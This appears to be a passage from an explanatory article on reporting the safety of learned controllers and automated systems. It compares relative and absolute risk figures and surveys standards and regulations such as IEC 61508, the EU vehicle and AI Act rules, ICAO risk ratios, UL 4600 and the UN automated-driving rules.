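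A more recent review, *How Difference Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2* (Benda, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues, 2025), draws on 101 studies and covers only members of the public. It found strong evidence that relative figures make a treatment seem more effective, and moderate to strong evidence that they increase people's intention to act. The "strong" rating for perceived effectiveness rests on two findings. In one, people already had the percentages with and without treatment, and adding the relative reduction still made the treatment seem more effective. Publishing both figures therefore lets readers check the claim, but the larger number may still influence them.

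Benda and colleagues similarly found that differences look larger when a graph shows only the people affected. A bar chart of 40 violations next to 20 would have this problem, but showing each count as part of 1,000 episodes would avoid it. The way absolute figures are presented matters too. People worried less about a side effect when they read that it would affect 3 more people in 100, on top of a baseline of 10, than when they compared 13 in 100 with 10 in 100.

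Neither review studied engineers. Cochrane's reviewers found no overall difference between health professionals and the public, which suggests that expertise in a subject gives little protection. But participants in these experiments typically read a short description of a treatment, while an engineer with the full paper can look up the violation rates in a table. The results probably apply best to people who see only an abstract or a press release, such as a manager deciding which robot to buy. Even for them the evidence is indirect, because none of the studies in the Cochrane review included policy makers or measured what people did. The reviewers rated the evidence as moderate in quality partly for such reasons.

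### The rule that medicine adopted

Medical journals responded with a reporting rule. Many endorse CONSORT, a checklist first published in 1996 for reports of randomised trials. Under the current version, researchers should report the result for each group for any yes-or-no outcome, along with both the absolute and the relative effect and their confidence intervals. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025) explains that neither effect is complete by itself, and that both doctors and the public tend to overestimate a benefit when they see only the relative one.

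Their example is a trial in premature babies. Of the babies treated early, 31.9% died or still needed oxygen at their expected date of delivery, compared with 38.2% of those treated later and only if necessary. The relative reduction was 16% (7% to 25%), and the absolute reduction was 6.3 percentage points (2.7 to 9.9).

The format works equally well for controllers. In the invented 1,000-episode test, the tuned baseline violated safety limits in 4% of episodes and the learned controller in 2%. If the episodes are independent, the relative reduction is 50% (interval 15% to 71%) and the absolute reduction is 2 percentage points (interval 0.5 to 3.5).

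Researchers do not always follow reporting checklists. According to *Protocol for a review of statistical methods used to estimate risk ratios*, only 8% to 20% of trials in past reviews gave both relative and absolute effects, and the absolute effect was missing much more often. *Current practice in analysing and reporting binary outcome data*, which found a rate of 8%, suggests that journals should either enforce the rule or relax it, and argues that the rate in each group plus one of the two effects can be enough for readers. This simpler rule would suit controllers, because a reader who has both violation rates can calculate either the relative or the absolute reduction, and authors may find it easier to follow. Robotics has no reporting rule as widely adopted as CONSORT, although the RAVE checklist covers some of the same topics for driverless cars.

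Giving both figures does not correct for a weak baseline. CONSORT deals with this in separate items, under which researchers should describe the comparison treatment in enough detail for others to replicate it and state how patients actually received it. For a controller, the equivalent would be the baseline's code and settings, along with the number of settings the developers tried for each method. Readers could then see whether, for example, the developers tried 50 settings for the new method and only one for the baseline.

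## What standards and regulators ask to be reported

Robotics has no counterpart to CONSORT, but a company that wants to sell a learned controller often has to satisfy a safety standard or an approval authority. Some of these rules limit how often a system may fail dangerously. Others require the company to judge and disclose the remaining risk, to compare accidents with and without a protective system, or to keep monitoring the system in use. Hardly any of them make the results public.

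### Dangerous failures per hour

IEC 61508 is the general international standard for electronic systems with a safety function, such as shutting down a chemical reactor when the pressure gets too high. It defines four safety integrity levels (SILs). If the function operates continuously or more than once a year, each level specifies a range for the number of dangerous failures per hour. If it operates less often, each level specifies a range for the probability that the function fails when it is required.

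| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Probability of failure when needed | Risk reduction factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 1% to 10% | 10 to 100 |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 0.1% to 1% | 100 to 1,000 |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 0.01% to 0.1% | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 0.001% to 0.01% | 10,000 to 100,000 |

A manual from the industrial sensor maker Pepperl+Fuchs gives the hourly range for SIL 2 as at most one dangerous failure per million hours (about 114 years) of continuous operation.

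The last column is a relative figure. The risk reduction factor (RRF) is the frequency of the accident without the safety function divided by the frequency that the operator can tolerate:

$$\text{RRF} = \frac{f_{\text{without}}}{f_{\text{tolerable}}} = \frac{1}{\text{permitted probability of failure when needed}}$$

Suppose a reactor would burst once in ten years without protection, and the operator can tolerate one burst in 20,000 years (the numbers are invented). The shutdown must make bursts 2,000 times less frequent, so it may fail at most once in every 2,000 times it is needed, which falls within SIL 3. This is a 99.95% reduction in the frequency of bursts.

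A worse baseline makes the percentage reduction in a research paper look better, but it makes a fixed tolerable frequency harder to meet. If the reactor would burst once in five years without the shutdown, the shutdown would have to make bursts 4,000 times less frequent to reach the tolerable frequency of once in 20,000 years.

IEC 61508 does not set a tolerable frequency. Part 5 of the standard, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010), describes several numerical and qualitative methods for choosing a level and leaves the choice to the industry concerned. The severity of an accident affects this choice, since an operator will tolerate a burst pipe more often than a burst reactor.

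A learned controller that steers a machine continuously is rated by its dangerous failures per hour. Omron's *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level Is Determined?* explains that the rate of dangerous failures then equals the hazard rate, and must be low enough by itself to meet the tolerable risk. Engineers usually avoid this requirement by leaving the controller outside the safety system and adding a separate function that can stop the machine. The standard allows this, but they may not claim fewer than one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours for a control system they haven't developed to the standard's safety requirements.

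### Acceptance criteria in EU vehicle law

The EU has approved driverless vehicles since 2022 under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426*. The regulation includes fixed tests. At speeds up to 60 km/h, the vehicle must avoid hitting a pedestrian who crosses in plain view at 5 km/h or less. If something hides the pedestrian until late, the vehicle must slow by at least 20 km/h before impact, which limits the severity of the collision.

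For a road user who cuts in, the law calculates how much warning the vehicle needs:

$$\text{TTC} = \frac{v_{\text{rel}}}{2\beta} + \rho + \frac{\tau}{2}$$

TTC is the time to collision at the moment of the cut-in, v_rel is the closing speed, β is the braking deceleration, ρ is the reaction time (0.1 seconds) and τ is the time the brakes take to reach full force. At a closing speed of 60 km/h, an ordinary vehicle must avoid the collision if the TTC is more than 1.64 seconds. A bus with standing passengers cannot brake as hard, so its threshold is 3.63 seconds. The requirement does not compare the vehicle with a competitor, so a manufacturer cannot improve its result on these tests by choosing a poor one.

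The tests cannot cover every situation, so the manufacturer also has to evaluate the risk that remains after its safety measures (the residual risk). The law prohibits "unreasonable risk", which it defines as an overall risk higher than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. The manufacturer itself sets the acceptance criteria, taking into account accident data, careful human driving and the state of the art.

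A footnote gives 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation as an "indicative" criterion, based on EU accidents involving buses, coaches, trucks and cars. The American death rate that Kalra and Paddock used is about 2.7 × 10⁻⁷ per hour at their assumed speed of 25 miles per hour. A fleet of 1,500 vehicles, each driving ten hours a day, that exactly met the EU figure would have about one death every 22 months.

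The footnote is not binding. *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426* (Ciuffo, Dona and colleagues, 2024), the Commission's guidance on the law, stresses that a manufacturer may use any metric, including a qualitative one, if it can show that the vehicle is at least as safe as comparable services. The manufacturer could instead measure deaths per kilometre or per trip, or injuries, collisions or impact energy. The guidance also points out that the footnote's figure comes from aggregated accident data and does not account for careful driving.

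The manufacturer also selects the comparable services, so it can choose a weak baseline. The manufacturer of a night shuttle, for example, might prefer to compare it with private cars at night rather than with professional bus drivers. The manufacturer has to justify its choice to the approval authority, so the comparison gets more scrutiny than one in a press release, but the law does not specify which services to use.

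Driverless cars that park themselves face a stricter rule. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) opened the way to their unlimited production, where approvals had previously been limited to 1,500 registrations per vehicle type a year. The cars may drive at no more than 30 km/h and must avoid all collisions with people or obstacles in their path. The approval authority, not the manufacturer, sets the criteria for passing the tests. Requiring zero collisions is realistic partly because a slow car can stop in a short distance. The requirement applies to behaviour in tests, so passing them does not prove that the car will never hit anyone.

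### Accepting and disclosing what remains

ISO/IEC Guide 51, which advises writers of safety standards, supplies much of the vocabulary, including the term residual risk. The 2014 edition defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, and tolerable risk as the level people accept in a given context, based on the current values of society. It defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, so a safe product can still hurt someone. For this reason, the guide discourages describing products as "safe" and recommends "protective helmet" over "safety helmet".

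Under the 2019 edition of ISO 14971, the standard on risk management for medical devices, the manufacturer sets its own criteria for acceptable risk before it evaluates the device. It then judges the residual risk of each hazard and of the device as a whole. If the overall risk is acceptable, the manufacturer must still tell users about the significant residual risks in the documents that come with the device.

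For an insulin pump, those documents might warn that a faulty glucose sensor can lead to too large a dose. The standard does not require a rate, so a patient may learn that low blood sugar can occur but not how often it did in trials. A percentage reduction, by contrast, gives a number but does not show how many violations remain.

The EU's AI Act places similar duties on providers of high-risk AI systems, which include safety components of electricity networks. Article 9 requires providers to reduce risks until they can judge the remaining risk acceptable, both for each hazard and overall. They must also test the system against metrics and probability thresholds they defined beforehand. Under Article 15, the instructions for use must state the system's accuracy and the metrics used to measure it.

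These duties do not apply yet. An amendment postponing them took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI embedded in regulated products. The delay was partly meant to give companies access to the supporting standards before the duties begin, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*. Driverless cars are largely outside these provisions because the Act leaves them to vehicle law.

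A declared accuracy can be as uninformative as a percentage reduction. A controller that makes 60 decisions a second with 99.9% accuracy makes an average of 3.6 mistakes a minute, and the accuracy figure doesn't show whether those mistakes are harmless or consecutive. Because the Act leaves the metric to the provider, much will depend on the standards still in preparation. Article 15 would already allow a provider to declare the number of violations per hour and the length of the longest one.

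### The risk ratio in aircraft collision avoidance

Aviation has a relative measure that works much better than most. Airliners carry a system that detects other aircraft on a collision course and instructs the pilots to climb or descend. Its performance requirement is a risk ratio, which is the probability of an accident with the system divided by the probability without it, over the same encounters.

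The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for aviation, limits the expected number of collisions with a collision avoidance system, as a fraction of the number expected without it, in Annex 10 to its founding convention. The limit is 0.18 if the other aircraft has no such system and 0.04 if both aircraft have one and both respond. If the other aircraft has one but doesn't respond, the limit is 0.32, because the two systems coordinate their instructions and one aircraft's instructions then assume a manoeuvre that the other doesn't make.

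Standards for newer systems use the same ratio. Those from RTCA, an American body that writes standards for aviation electronics, cover the ACAS X family, whose decision rules come from numerical optimization using a model of air traffic. ASTM's specification F3442 covers smaller drones. Its ratio is based on near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. The limit on this ratio is 0.18 for encounters with aircraft that broadcast their position and 0.30 for encounters with those that do not.

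A risk ratio adds together unresolved accidents, which the system failed to prevent, and induced accidents, which it caused. For instance, the system might induce an accident by telling a pilot to climb into the path of an aircraft that would have passed safely above.

$$\text{risk ratio} = \frac{N_{\text{unresolved}} + N_{\text{induced}}}{N_{\text{without}}}$$

In an example with invented numbers, engineers simulate a million encounters between two aircraft, and 10,000 end in a collision when neither aircraft has a collision avoidance system. The engineers then run the same encounters with two competing designs for the system.

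| | No system | Design 1 | Design 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unresolved collisions | 10,000 | 1,500 | 500 |
| Induced collisions | 0 | 300 | 1,300 |
| Risk ratio | 1 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Collisions in quieter airspace | 1,000 | 453 | 1,362 |
| Risk ratio in quieter airspace | 1 | 0.45 | 1.36 |

Both designs just meet the limit of 0.18, so an engineer who saw only that ratio would have no reason to prefer either. The last two rows apply them to airspace where only 1,000 encounters in a million would otherwise end in a collision, assuming that each design keeps the same chance of failing in a dangerous encounter and of causing a collision in a harmless one. Design 1 still prevents more than half of the collisions, but Design 2 causes more than it prevents. This can happen wherever violations are rare and a filter causes some of its own.

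Induced accidents may also deserve more weight than unresolved ones, since they can kill people who would have been safe without the system. Reporting the two separately requires no new data, because the engineers already have the result of every encounter with and without the system. Developers of learned controllers could report violations the same way if they run a baseline on the same simulated episodes.

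The ICAO ratio means the same thing for every system that passes, because the developer chooses neither the baseline nor the encounters. The baseline is "no system", which is about as weak as possible and would be a reason for suspicion in a research paper. The standard specifies a model of encounters, including their altitudes, speeds and angles of approach, and the pilot's reaction, which starts five seconds after the first instruction. It also fixes the ratio a system must achieve. A developer therefore cannot get from 0.25 to 0.18 by finding a weaker baseline or easier encounters.

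The ratio is relative, so working out the risk to passengers also requires the rate without the system, which depends on how crowded the airspace is. The ratio also holds only if pilots obey the system's instructions. If they ignored one instruction in five and those encounters kept their original risk, a ratio of 0.18 would become 0.34.

### Monitoring after release

UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, is built around the safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. A safety performance indicator is a measurement, with a threshold, that tests one claim in that argument. If a company claims that its cars leave cyclists enough room, the indicator might be the number of passes closer than 1.5 metres per 1,000 km. Exceeding the threshold disproves the claim even if no cyclist gets hurt. Under UL 4600, the developer chooses the indicators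 and their thresholds.

ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing breaks but the system isn't good enough for the situation, which matter especially for learned controllers. A camera network may work as designed and still miss a person in dark clothing. Under the 2022 edition, the developer looks for such situations, sets an acceptance criterion for the risk from those that remain, known and unknown, and keeps watching for new ones after release. The standard sets no general numerical value for that criterion.

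The newest rules are the first global ones for automated driving, which the UN forum that harmonises vehicle regulations approved in June 2026. They require performance at least as good as a competent human driver's, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). There are two versions because countries belong to two agreements. UN Regulation 185 is for countries that recognise each other's vehicle approvals. Global Technical Regulation 26 is for members of the other agreement, including the United States, and has to go through each country's legislative process, as NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains.

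Regulation 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified its member countries of the draft on 30 July 2026. It will count as adopted after six months, at the end of January 2027, unless more than a fifth of the countries in the agreement object.

Both versions rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, safety case and reports from the road than on tests with a fixed pass mark, according to a record of the forum's March session posted on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that catalogues these documents. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the law firm Sidley, also notes that the draft contained no single performance figure. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises proposed guidance on the "competent and careful human driver". Each manufacturer would explain how it determines what such a driver can do. The manufacturer may combine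 several approaches, which the guidance does not rank.

Consumer Reports (2026), an American consumer organisation, objected in its comments on the draft that a hypothetical driver is a sound general idea but useless for enforcement without objective criteria. It also asked for mileage to be reported alongside crashes. Because American manufacturers certify their own vehicles, it worried that a safety case would become paperwork that nobody outside the company checks.

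The objection is reasonable, because a manufacturer that defines the careful driver also decides how hard it is to find fault with its system. Officials are still working on the details. A United Kingdom paper for an October 2026 meeting, listed by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), identifies requirements in Regulation 185 that have no matching assessment provision.

The European Commission's paper for the same meeting tests possible indicators on recorded human driving, including 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Given a random crash and a random stretch of normal driving, the gap to the vehicle ahead identifies the crash about 88% of the time (a score of 0.883, where guessing scores 0.5). This is useful for early warning because near misses are much more common than crashes. But normal driving is far more common still, so most of the close gaps a fleet records will be harmless, and a fall in their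 number would not by itself show that crashes had fallen.

### Who sees the results

| Rule | Who decides what is acceptable | Who receives the results |
|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508 | The operator or its regulator, within the standard's bands | Assessors, and buyers of certified parts |
| EU law on driverless vehicles | The manufacturer, apart from the fixed tests | The approval authority |
| ISO 14971 | The manufacturer | Users, for significant residual risks |
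| EU AI Act | The provider | Organisations that use the system, for accuracy, and authorities |
| ICAO and ASTM risk ratios | The standard | The aviation authority |
| UL 4600 | The developer | Assessors |
| ISO 21448 | The developer | No fixed recipient |
| UN rules on automated driving | The manufacturer, subject to the authority's review | The approval authority or national regulator |

None of these rules prescribes a public format for results that shows the violation rate, exposure and baseline together. ISO 14971 and the AI Act come closest because some of the information reaches users, but neither specifies which numbers to include. The other rules lead to an argument or a set of figures for an assessor or official. American crash reports are public, but they are separate from these safety arguments and don't include mileage. They are also subject to the reporting thresholds that complicated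 the comparisons with Waymo.

A safety case may reveal trade secrets or weaknesses that an attacker could use, and engineers may write more frankly if competitors cannot read it. These reasons for confidentiality do not apply to a count of violations and the hours over which they occurred. Regulators could require public reporting of those figures and leave the full safety case confidential.

### Whether anyone can verify a target for learned software

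Critics of numerical targets object that nobody can show that learned software meets them. Confirming the EU's target of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour with 95% confidence takes about 30 million hours without a death, by the rule of three. Waymo's 271 million driverless miles amount to roughly 11 million hours at 25 miles per hour. A fleet of 1,500 vehicles driving ten hours a day would need five and a half years to drive 30 million hours.

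*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) describes the same difficulty under ISO 21448. If engineers calculate the required test distance for highly automated cars as they do for driver assistance, it becomes too long to drive in practice. The paper quotes a draft ISO document that suggests about as much road testing for cars that drive themselves but may ask the driver to take over as for today's assistance systems. That amount is practical, but it is no longer tied to the risk that the testing is supposed to rule out.

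IEC 61508 partly supports the critics. Its failure calculations cover random hardware faults, such as a component that wears out. For software, the standard prescribes development methods that get stricter at higher safety integrity levels, because a software fault is a design error that recurs whenever the same conditions do. Many of those methods involve tracing each line of code to a requirement, which is impossible for the weights of a neural network. At the October meeting, Japan raised the related concern that when a single network handles everything in a car from camera images to steering, investigators may be unable to reproduce a failure or find its cause.

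Using human drivers as the benchmark does not avoid the problem. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) discusses how to quantify "unreasonable risk" and "competent and careful" driving. In one method, expert assessors ride along with human drivers and rate them, but it would need to be expanded considerably to cover Europe's many traffic situations and driving cultures.

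Those who keep numerical targets reply that a software fault still produces failures at some average rate, because the conditions that trigger it arise at some rate. They can also estimate that rate without 30 million hours of driving. Ciuffo and colleagues accept simulations of many scenarios, weighted by how often each occurs on the road, and replays of old test drives with the new software. A developer may also break a failure into parts and test each separately.

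Suppose a car fails to see a pedestrian only if its camera and its laser scanner both miss the person, and each does so once in 10,000 encounters. If the misses are independent, both sensors fail once in 100 million encounters. Testing that rate directly would take about 300 million encounters without a joint miss, but testing each sensor separately takes only about 30,000 without a miss. This saving is valid only if the misses are independent. If fog makes the scanner fail in 1% of the cases where the camera does, joint misses are 100 times as common as calculated.

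Like importance sampling, the simulations depend on assumed frequencies. Ciuffo and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend combining the numbers with qualitative arguments. So the critics are right that no one can confirm a target as low as 10⁻⁷ before release without assumptions that may be wrong.

A numerical target is still worth having, because disproving it takes much less driving than confirming it. If a fleet really met a target of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour, the chance of three or more deaths in its first five million hours would be only about 1.4%. Three deaths would be strong evidence that the safety case was wrong, and the authority could act on it. A manufacturer that had promised only to match a careful driver could dispute what such a driver would have done.
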